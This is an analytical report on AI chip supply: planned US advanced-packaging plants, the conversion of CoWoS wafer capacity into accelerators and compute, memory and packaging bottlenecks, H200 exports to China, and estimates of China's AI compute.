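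Amkor announced the second phase in September, saying customers' commitments had exceeded the 33,000 square metres of cleanroom planned for the first. The second phase will add 60,000 square metres, with construction from late 2027 to the end of 2029. If the new space were as productive per square metre as the first phase, the campus could handle about 70,000 wafers a month. This estimate is rough because Amkor has not said how it will divide the space between packaging, testing and other work.

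Zonebourse reports that by late October Amkor expected to complete the first phase at the end of 2027 and install the equipment in 2028, about six months later than it had planned in March. Amkor (2026) also set its 2026 capital spending at about $2.5 billion, the bottom of its earlier range. The March schedule allowed six to nine months between finishing a building and starting production. If that interval holds, the first phase would start production in the second half of 2028 and the second phase in 2030.

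### Which steps Amkor will do

Even when the first phase opens, Amkor may not be able to package an Nvidia accelerator there on its own. In April 2026, 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* reported that TSMC would do the chip-on-wafer stage of CoWoS in its own Arizona plant. Amkor and SPIL, an ASE subsidiary that is also planning an Arizona plant, would have lines for the second stage, bonding the interposer to the substrate. Amkor would also package Apple's chips with InFO, a TSMC process widely used for phone processors.

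If that plan still holds, dies made in Arizona for CoWoS accelerators must go to Taiwan for the chip-on-wafer stage until TSMC's local plant opens. Amkor could avoid this by offering a complete process of its own. Its agreement with Nvidia covers the development of new packaging technologies, but Nvidia would have to design a chip for such a process and qualify it. The capacity of Amkor's plant, 25,000 wafers a month, is therefore a poor measure of how many accelerators it will produce, since some of that capacity may go to phone chips and some to only half of the CoWoS process.

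### TSMC's own packaging plants

TSMC has changed its packaging plans for Arizona several times. In August 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025) relayed a report of two plants, one for die stacking and chip-on-wafer work and the other for CoPoS, a newer process that builds packages on large panels. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) cited reports that TSMC could not wait for a new site and would use part of its existing campus.

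TSMC had begun construction by April 2026. Zhang told Reuters that the company aimed to have CoWoS and 3D-IC, or die stacking, in Arizona before 2029. That target is close to the 2028 date reported a year earlier, but by early December the first plant was still in the early stages of construction. According to GeekRadar, TSMC's latest statement does not specify which chips the plant will package or when. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC dropped the panel process from its first American plants because Nvidia and AMD so badly needed CoWoS and die stacking.

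TSMC's current Arizona plans include two packaging plants, six chip factories and a research centre. In July 2026 it said it intended to build more packaging plants and chip factories as part of a total investment of $265 billion, but it has not published the capacity of any of the packaging plants. Over the next few years, TSMC expects to build 13 chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. Qin and Yang report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that one packaging plant in Chiayi is already in mass production.

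### Intel in New Mexico and SK hynix in Indiana

Intel already does advanced packaging in the United States. In May 2021 it announced a $3.5 billion investment in its site at Rio Rancho, New Mexico, and it opened the resulting plant, Fab 9, in January 2024. The plant mainly uses Foveros, which stacks dies, and Intel also uses the site for EMIB. Intel's plant may be why Amkor calls its own campus the country's first high-volume advanced packaging site run by an OSAT, rather than the first overall. Intel has difficulty attracting outside customers because a designer would have to adapt a CoWoS chip to Intel's process and qualify it again.

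SK hynix's HBM plant will be in West Lafayette, Indiana. The city council approved the rezoning of the site in May 2025 over some residents' opposition. The company first aimed for production in the second half of 2028 and now aims for late 2028. The finished stacks will still need a plant that can join them to a processor, so getting them into an American accelerator depends on TSMC, Amkor or Intel.

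| Plant | Technology | Capacity | First production | Change in schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Arizona | InFO and the second stage of CoWoS, reportedly | 25,000 wafers a month in phase 1 | 2028 | About two years later than the 2023 plan |
| TSMC, Arizona | CoWoS and die stacking | Not disclosed | Before 2029 | Little change in date, but a different mix of processes |
| Intel, New Mexico | Foveros and EMIB | Not disclosed | Opened in January 2024 | Already open |
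| SK hynix, Indiana | HBM stacking and packaging | Not disclosed | Late 2028 | Little change since 2024 |

### Why Arizona's Blackwell dies go to Taiwan

James (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that TSMC was still packaging every Arizona-made Blackwell die in Taiwan in July 2026. Nvidia designed Blackwell for CoWoS-L packaging, and TSMC had no CoWoS line in the United States. Intel's New Mexico plant could not simply take over the work because it uses different processes. Flying the dies across the Pacific also costs little compared with the price of a finished accelerator.

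On 5 December 2026, TSMC's Arizona packaging plant was still in early construction, and Amkor did not expect to finish its first building for another year. On current schedules, Amkor could do the final packaging step for Arizona-made dies in the second half of 2028. The whole CoWoS process could take place in Arizona once TSMC's plant opened, at the end of 2028 or later.

This limits how much the Arizona chip factories can increase the supply of compute. When packaging is the bottleneck, making more Blackwell wafers in Arizona doesn't let Nvidia ship more accelerators, because those wafers must wait to be packaged in Taiwan along with the wafers made there.

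### Telling a plant from an announcement

A company's total announced investment is weak evidence that it will build a particular plant, because such totals combine plants under construction with ones that have no start date. At a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, President Trump put TSMC's Arizona investment at $365 billion. TSMC then confirmed that the figure was still $265 billion, including the extra $100 billion announced in July, GeekRadar reports.

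Company announcements are more useful when they give a process, a monthly capacity and an opening date, because investors can check these later. Permits and construction are stronger evidence that a plant will open. TSMC was applying for a permit for its packaging plant in January, according to ANI's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*, and had started building by April. Equipment is the next sign, since a company is unlikely to install specialised tools unless it expects to use them. Suppliers also show confidence when they invest nearby. Gudeng, a Taiwanese company that makes handling products for wafers and packages, opened an Arizona plant in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC supplier Gudeng launches operations at Arizona plant* (2026). But Gudeng can also sell to TSMC's chip factories, so its plant is weaker evidence of progress in packaging.

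The best evidence that a packaging plant has entered production is a customer's announcement that a named chip from the plant has passed qualification. Trade statistics could provide another check, because US exports of unpackaged dies to Taiwan should fall when US plants start packaging them, unless Arizona's wafer output grows faster than US packaging.

By these standards, Intel has a working plant, and Amkor's first phase is under construction, with at least one customer paying in advance. TSMC's packaging plant is at an earlier stage. Amkor's second phase is only a plan, although the customers' commitments make it more credible than most. Commerce knows more about Amkor's progress than outsiders do, because it pays the grant only as the company reaches milestones. Commerce should publish the date and purpose of each payment, leaving out details that would help competitors.

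### Public money or customer demand

Amkor's grant is small compared with the cost of its campus, but its total public support could be large. According to MarketBeat, the company said in March 2026 that it could receive up to about $2.8 billion in government support for what was then a $7 billion project, almost exactly the sum of the grant and the maximum tax credit. Taxpayers might therefore cover about 40 percent of the cost, while Nvidia would provide at most $1.5 billion for Arizona. Nvidia will also expect packaging services in return for its prepayment, whereas Amkor can keep the public money if it meets the conditions.

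Nvidia's money has two advantages over the subsidies. A prepayment can help pay for construction, whereas the grant and the tax credit arrive later. A customer that has paid in advance also has a strong reason to send its engineers to qualify the line and raise its yield.

Customer demand does not always favour American sites. Nvidia has committed almost as much to Amkor's expansion in South Korea as in Arizona, and TSMC is building mostly in Taiwan. TSMC says it expands abroad mainly because customers want local capacity, and with help from the American government (吳, 2026, *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*). ANI reports that American customers persuaded TSMC to bring forward production at its second Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027. The US Commerce Department credits a trade deal with Taiwan for TSMC's latest expansion in *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor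 Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Both TSMC's and the administration's accounts are self-serving, since TSMC wants to look responsive to its customers and the administration wants credit for the investment.

Tariffs may matter too. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC wants to package Arizona chips locally to avoid a duty of at least 15 percent when they return from Taiwan. Accelerators are currently exempt if they go to American data centres, so for them local packaging would be insurance against a wider tariff. CHIPS Act grants are a less likely explanation for the packaging plants. TSMC's $6.6 billion award supported an earlier plan for three chip factories, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The tax credit could still have influenced the timing, because TSMC began work on the first packaging plant in the last year that new construction qualifies.

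Intel announced its New Mexico investment more than a year before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, although the industry was already lobbying for subsidies. Public support probably mattered more to Amkor and SK hynix, which announced their plants later. Since then, customers' commitments have driven Amkor's expansion, so a larger grant for its cleanrooms would probably achieve little. The government could do more by paying for substrate plants and technician training, which all the packagers need and no single customer has much reason to fund.

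## Calculating how many AI chips packaging capacity yields

Packaging companies state their capacity in wafers per month. An analyst can convert that into chips, and then into compute, with two formulas:

Accelerators = wafers packaged × share used for accelerators × packages per wafer × yield

Compute = accelerators × performance of each chip

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the first formula in reverse to calculate, from chip sales, how many interposer wafers each designer has used. Foundries print the processors on separate wafers.

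### World capacity and who uses it

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. The usual estimate for 2026 is 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) attributes this estimate to the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News, though later writers have credited it to TrendForce. The newspaper also estimates 50,000 to 60,000 wafers of new capacity at OSATs. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives TSMC's target as 125,000, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of just over 106,000.

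Forecasts for 2027 differ much more. *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley report (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026), predicts that TSMC will reach 165,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, and Tom's Hardware mentions a target of 227,000. New packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), so TSMC has to order soon to reach the higher figure.

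Chan and colleagues also estimate how many wafers each customer will use in 2026, at TSMC and the OSATs together:

| Customer | Wafers in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 875,000 | 59% |
| Broadcom, largely for Google's chips | 290,000 | 20% |
| AMD, including Xilinx | 140,000 | 9% |
| Amazon, through two design firms | 88,000 | 6% |
| MediaTek, for Google's chips | 40,000 | 3% |
| Others | 46,000 | 3% |

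The total of about 1.48 million is more than twice 2025's 690,000. Other analysts' estimates for Nvidia are lower. DigiTimes put the company's bookings at 800,000 to 850,000, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, and KeyBanc forecast 650,000, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*.

About 79 percent of the wafers in the Morgan Stanley breakdown go to accelerators. Most of the rest go to server CPUs and networking chips, which increasingly compete for the same packaging lines. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, because AI agents need a lot of ordinary processing as well as accelerators (Yang 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

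### From wafers to compute

The table uses the midpoint of the newspaper's range for TSMC and assumes that every accelerator is the same model. The number of packages per wafer comes from Chan and colleagues, and the yield is TSMC's figure for large packages.

| Step | All B300 | All Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Share used for accelerators | 79% | 79% |
| Packages per wafer | 14 | 8 |
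| Yield | 98% | 98% |
| Accelerators per month | 1.41 million | 805,000 |
| TPP compared with an H100 | 3.4 times | 8.4 times |
| H100-equivalents per month | 4.8 million | 6.8 million |

With 120,000 to 140,000 wafers, the result for Rubin is 740,000 to 870,000 chips a month. SemiAnalysis's early specification for Rubin is 33,300 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 133,200. The B300's advantage over the H100 also depends on 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast, so a month's output of B300s would equal 3.2 million H100s.

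One month's production of Rubins at this rate would have about four times the computing power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Actual production is far lower. Chan and colleagues expected about 2.1 million Rubins in all of 2026, because Nvidia began the year making Blackwell chips and because making Rubins requires more than packaging.

### Checking the result against Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so the chips sold that quarter entered packaging in June, July and August. If TSMC's packaging capacity grew steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, it averaged about 102,000 a month over that period, or 306,000 in total. Chan and colleagues' figures imply that B300s and Rubins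 take about 54 percent of TSMC's output over the year, which gives 165,000 wafers for the three months.

Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Assuming Nvidia received $50,000 per Rubin chip, that revenue represents about 400,000 chips, which would take 51,000 wafers. The other 114,000 wafers would make about 1.57 million B300s. Subtracting Rubin revenue and the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China leaves $85.2 billion, or about $54,000 per B300.

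That is probably more than a B300 sells for by itself. At $35,000 to $40,000 each, the chips would account for $55 billion to $63 billion, leaving a gap of $22 billion to $30 billion. Most of the gap probably comes from CPUs, network switches and other parts of complete racks, which data-centre revenue also includes. Nvidia may also have sold chips from stock, or used packaging lines meant for Rubin to make more B300s.

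The same check helps choose between the estimates of Nvidia's share. If Nvidia had only the 650,000 wafers that KeyBanc forecast for the year, the remaining revenue would come to almost $87,000 for each B300. Networking and CPUs could hardly explain such a large difference, so the higher estimates are more likely to be right.

### Why larger packages reduce the number per wafer

A CoWoS wafer is a disc 300 millimetres across, and Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 millimetres are unusable. One reticle is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quad-Die-Package*. A square package of 5.5 reticles, the largest that TSMC now makes in volume, measures about 69 millimetres on each side, and about 10 fit on a wafer. A 14-reticle package measures about 110 millimetres on each side, and only 3 fit. Making the package 2.5 times as large reduces the number per wafer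 by more than two-thirds because larger squares waste more space at the wafer's edge.

A wafer can yield more compute even when it holds fewer packages. One wafer holds 27 H200s, 14 B300s or 8 Rubins, which by TPP equal 27, 48 and 67 H100s respectively. The performance of Nvidia's newer chips has so far increased faster than their size. An official who counts only chips would therefore conclude that output per wafer is falling, even though compute per wafer is rising.

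Very large packages also tend to warp. Hardwareluxx relays a report that Nvidia dropped a version of Rubin Ultra with four processor dies, and speculation that the package bent too much for every die to make contact with the substrate. Rectangular panels would reduce the waste at the edges of round wafers. A 600-millimetre square panel, the size Arizona State University is testing, has five times the area of a wafer but could hold more than eight times as many 14-reticle packages (25 instead of 3). TSMC plans pilot production of its own panel process in mid-2027, and TrendForce expects Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, to be the first product to use it.

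### Which limit binds now

HBM is the tightest limit on production of the newest accelerators, and packaging is a close second. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used 97 percent of the world's HBM and 84 percent of its CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the memory shortage was likely to last through 2027, and that customers had offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines at SK Hynix. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October, mainly because it signed multiyear contracts for memory.

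The most direct evidence is KeyBanc's 2026 forecast for Rubin, which it cut from 2 million chips to 1.5 million because HBM4, the new memory that Rubin uses, was late. KeyBanc made the cut even though it expected Nvidia's packaging capacity to grow by 76 percent that year.

Packaging capacity is also short. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had a reason to stress demand for TSMC's product. TSMC's purchasing is stronger evidence of a shortage, because the company has reportedly stopped negotiating discounts on tools to get them sooner. It is also considering a 20 percent price increase for CoWoS.

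Estimates of the packaging shortfall range from 30 percent, according to Handel Jones in The Indian Express, to 10 percent, which investors quoted by Economic Daily News expect at the end of 2026. Even at 10 percent, extra memory alone would not let TSMC's customers build all the accelerators they want. Testing also slows production. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip, and that a Rubin may take seven times as long.

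The change from Blackwell to Rubin could make packaging a tighter limit than memory again once memory makers can supply enough HBM4. Rubin and the B300, a Blackwell chip, each carry 288 gigabytes of memory, so a wafer of 14 B300s needs 4,032 gigabytes and a wafer of 8 Rubins needs only 2,304. Each gigabyte therefore requires 75 percent more packaging capacity with Rubin. Whether packaging becomes the bottleneck depends largely on which 2027 capacity forecast is right.

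The supply of leading-edge wafers has limited AI chip production less than packaging has, but that is changing as accelerators move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expected demand for this process to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. It also expected AI's share of the output to rise from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent in 2027.

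The 805,000 Rubins a month in the table would need about 64,000 of these wafers, or 39 percent of the 165,000 a month that Zeng gives as TSMC's target. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the wafers now used for smartphones would be enough for 700,000 Rubins. AI companies could therefore get some additional wafers from smartphone production, but the same capacity can be reallocated only once.

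Evidence on substrates is limited. Borecraft's blog post *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026) reports that supply is tight enough for customers to sign multi-year contracts. Amkor warned of a shortage in April, but Chan and colleagues expected substrate capacity to keep pace with wafers, packaging and memory. Substrates may delay particular products without limiting the total number of AI chips.

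Electric power limits how many chips buyers can install, but this affects production only if they cancel orders. If each Rubin needs 3 kilowatts, including its share of the rack and cooling, a month's output at the rate in the table would need about 2.4 gigawatts. Nvidia now advertises its Rubin racks by their output per megawatt, about ten times that of its first Blackwell racks, and Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, concludes that Nvidia is treating electricity as scarcer than silicon. But Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 21 percent in a single quarter, and its largest customers had their first Rubin systems running within about a month, so buyers as a group could still install the chips.

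A packaging subsidy can therefore raise the supply of compute only if the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows too. A new packaging plant that opened in 2026 would have competed with existing ones for the same HBM. By 2028, when the American plants open, a different input may be in short supply.

### What the planned American plants could produce

Amkor's first phase in Arizona is the only planned American CoWoS plant with a published capacity, 25,000 wafers a month. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cites Taiwanese reports that TSMC will expand its CoWoS capacity from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, partly in Arizona and partly in Taiwan. The table's range for TSMC's Arizona plant is a guess, which assumes that Arizona gets between a tenth and a quarter of that increase. TecnoAndroid also gives analysts' estimates for Intel's EMIB-T, converted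 into CoWoS wafers.

| Company | Wafers per month | Rubin-sized accelerators per year |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Arizona, first phase | 25,000 | 0.5 to 1.9 million |
| TSMC, Arizona | 13,000 to 33,000 (assumed) | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Intel, all sites, 2028 | 40,000 to 45,000 | 3.0 to 3.3 million |

Amkor's lower figure assumes that a quarter of its wafers carry accelerators and that 90 percent of the packages work. The higher figure assumes 79 and 98 percent, as do the figures in the other rows. Adding Amkor's figure to TSMC's would double-count many of the same chips, because they would pass through both plants, one for each stage of CoWoS. Intel's figure covers the whole company, including its packaging in Asia. Its process is best suited to custom chips such as Google's and Amazon's.

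The two Arizona plants together might therefore complete between 0.5 and 2.5 million accelerators in 2029, their first full year. If OpenAI's fleet doubled every year from the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025, it would have to add 13.6 million in 2029, or about 1.6 million Rubins. Arizona could supply between a third and one and a half times that number. But OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in 2025. If it kept growing at close to that pace, even the highest estimate would cover only a small part of this one developer's needs.

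Larger packages would lower all these numbers. If customers moved to 14-reticle packages by 2029, the same wafers would yield three-eighths as many chips, though each would be more powerful. The plants will also depend on other suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that GlobalFoundries has agreed to make silicon interposers for TSMC in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract, with output due to increase in the first half of 2028. The United States will have no comparable source of finished HBM until SK hynix opens its Indiana plant in late 2028.

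### When an H200 for China displaces an American chip

Whether an exporter can honestly certify that H200 sales to China will not hurt American supply depends mainly on when Nvidia had the chips made. The table, based on Chan and colleagues' figures, shows the inputs used by 100,000 new H200s and how many B300s each input could supply.

| Input | Amount in 100,000 H200s | B300s it could supply |
|---|---|---|
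| CoWoS packaging | 3,800 wafers | 52,000 |
| HBM3E memory | 14.4 million gigabytes | 50,000 |
| 4-nanometre logic | 2,800 wafers | 35,000 |

These numbers can't be added together, because each B300 needs all three inputs. With only the inputs from the 100,000 H200s, Nvidia could make 35,000 B300s. If it could also buy more logic wafers, which have been the easiest of the three to get, memory would limit it to 50,000. Measured by TPP, those 50,000 chips equal about 170,000 H100s, so American buyers could lose more compute than China gained.

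Displacement is most likely to happen through memory. The H200 uses stacks of 8 dies and the B300 stacks of 12, but both use 3-gigabyte dies, and two H200s use as much memory as one B300. Rubin is less likely to be displaced because it uses HBM4 and 3-nanometre wafers, although a memory maker could move production from one generation to the next over several months.

Packaging is harder to judge because the H200 uses CoWoS-S and the newer chips use CoWoS-L. Chan and colleagues assign 75,000 wafers to the H200 in 2026, the same number of CoWoS-S wafers they expect Amkor to process for Nvidia. If Amkor does package the H200s, they take no space on TSMC's lines. They also no longer compete with Google's chips at Amkor, since Chan and colleagues now expect TSMC to package all of those. But Morgan Stanley said earlier that Nvidia could take CoWoS-S capacity that AMD and Broadcom released and convert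 it to CoWoS-L, according to Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley*. The owner of a line that packages H200s for a year may therefore have been able to convert it to CoWoS-L instead.

Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia had already used the memory, packaging and wafers needed to make them, so selling them to China in 2026 could not slow Blackwell production and could harm only American customers who wanted H200s.

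Nvidia's inventory could have covered about 80 percent of the 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China. AMD was to supply some of those chips, so the inventory could probably have covered all of Nvidia's share. But Chan and colleagues expected Nvidia to have another 2 million H200s made in 2026. If it did, those H200s used enough memory for about a million B300s, or 18 percent of the B300s in the same forecast. Nvidia may have cut that production when Beijing turned away deliveries.

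A chip made for China can also displace American supply even if its sale is later blocked, and by as much as if the sale had gone ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s left when Washington imposed the licence requirement in April 2025. TSMC had packaged most of them the previous winter, when the four American designers were using 98 or 99 percent of CoWoS capacity. The H20 has the same processor die as the H200, so Nvidia could have used nearly all of the capacity that went to these H20s for chips that American customers wanted.

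BIS could make the supply certification much easier to check by requiring the date and place of packaging for each batch. It could accept chips packaged before the application if no American customer had ordered them. For new production, it could ask the exporter to show that its memory supplier had no unfilled American orders for HBM3E, which few applicants could have done in 2026. The current wording does not mention memory, the input most likely to be scarce.

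## Estimating the effect on China's compute and AI models

Chinese companies will probably end 2026 with the computing power of about 4.7 million H100s. They import some chips legally, buy others from smugglers, rent capacity in foreign data centres and buy accelerators from Chinese designers. Export controls affect each source differently, so an analyst has to count them separately.

### Counting China's compute

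The April figures below and their 90 percent ranges come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip Chinese companies had obtained by any means. The December column is a rough update based on later evidence. Both columns are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Source | April 2026 (range) | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 (0.40 to 0.57) | 0.7 |
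| Smuggled chips | 0.45 (0.19 to 1.35) | 0.9 |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1.03 (0.6 to 1.8) | 1.1 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.1) | 2.0 |
| Total | 2.8 (1.8 to 4.8) | 4.7 |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies. ChinaTalk's figure includes about 1.5 million H20s, which equal only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, so the table understates their value for inference. The update adds about 90,000 H200s, based on Nvidia's licensed sales. It also counts graphics cards, of which Chinese companies bought more than a million in 2026 to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A card that avoids the controls must have a TPP below 4,800, or 0.3 of an H100's, so a million cards add at most 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the table includes half of that.

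Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that illegal imports provide about a fifth of China's supply, or about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was 660,000, which implies that smugglers brought in about 240,000 during 2026, half as many as in 2025. A slowdown is plausible because Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began requiring export permits, according to 80,000 Hours. However, smugglers may have moved to other routes.

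Rented capacity is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk ran a simulation based on known clusters in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, then scaled up the result to account for undiscovered ones. IFP estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). According to IFP's underlying numbers, reported by the Russian site ServerNews, rented capacity would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million, and China's total from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. IFP published the forecast with a call for tighter rules on renting, so the forecast presumably assumes that the old rules continued. If the November rule stopped all growth in renting but nothing else changed, China would still reach 7 million in 2027.

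The update adds 2026 production to ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, or about 80 percent of domestic output, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million.

The updated total is close to IFP's 4.6 million, but this is only a partial check because the smuggling and rental figures rely on IFP. If the uncertainty is proportionally as wide as it was in April, the true total could be anywhere from 3 million to 8 million. In November, ChinaTalk estimated that China rented about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and that these provided a fifth of its compute, which implies a total of about 6 million.

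In April, a companion article by ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese AI services need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is weak support because the calculation assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, and assuming 10 percent would double the answer.

Chinese government figures are a better check. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* reports an official total of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) indicates that the official series counts 16-bit operations. An H100 performs 0.989 petaflops at 16 bits, so the total equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's April count was 1.8 million, excluding rented chips. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reports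 that the official figure had risen to 2.592 million petaflops, or 2.6 million H100s, by the end of September 2026. At that pace it would reach 3 million H100s in December. The table's figure for chips inside China is higher, at 3.6 million. Unreported smuggled chips may partly explain the difference, since their owners have good reason not to report them.

### Comparing China with the United States

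Published estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese AI compute range from about five to one to more than twenty to one, largely because they measure different things. Tao cites 2025 estimates from Epoch AI that the United States had about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China had 15 percent. Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5 percent as much AI compute as the United States.

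By a rough calculation, the United States has about 6.4 times as much AI compute as China. ChinaTalk estimated that leading chip designers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship another 23 million this year. If the United States has 70 percent of those 43 million, it has about 30 million, compared with China's 4.7 million. The ratio would be higher if it included the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD added in 2026, and lower if many of Nvidia's newest chips have not been installed yet.

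IFP says the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. That may well be right for training, since American laboratories have much larger clusters of the newest chips. It can't be the ratio of total compute, because 16 times China's 4.6 million is 74 million, probably more than the whole world has.

### What limits Chinese chip production

A Chinese accelerator needs processor dies, memory and packaging, and US restrictions are tightest on the equipment for making the dies. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very small features. The American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to use older deep ultraviolet machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and creates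 more chances for error.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030. Hindustan Times reports that SMIC is also expanding slowly because it struggles to obtain high-end tools. But enforcement of the export controls has had gaps. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) describes listed Chinese companies building physical bridges to unlisted factories next door so they could use the equipment there.

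Defects make large dies especially expensive. If they occur evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies falls exponentially with die area:

Yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size using a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70 percent of those dies worked, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. Huawei's Ascend 910C used two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, its 2026 chip, Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect rate in the example, this would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. A wafer would provide about 50 good dies instead of 14, because more dies would fit on it and a larger share would work.

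At 50 good dies per wafer, Huawei would need about 43,000 wafers for all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, before packaging losses. That is fewer than 4,000 wafers a month. HBM is a tighter constraint, as Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production shows:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
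| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips have Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Huawei therefore designed the 950PR around a slower type of memory. The chip's memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C, so Huawei markets it for reading a user's prompt, which needs more arithmetic and less bandwidth than writing the reply.

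Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's output of HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, is usable. Raising that share to three-fifths would triple the usable supply from the same number of wafers.

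More memory will only partly close Huawei's compute gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia would also get 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte of memory in 2026, and 9 times as much in 2028. Combined, these figures give Nvidia about 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

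### What packaging can make up for

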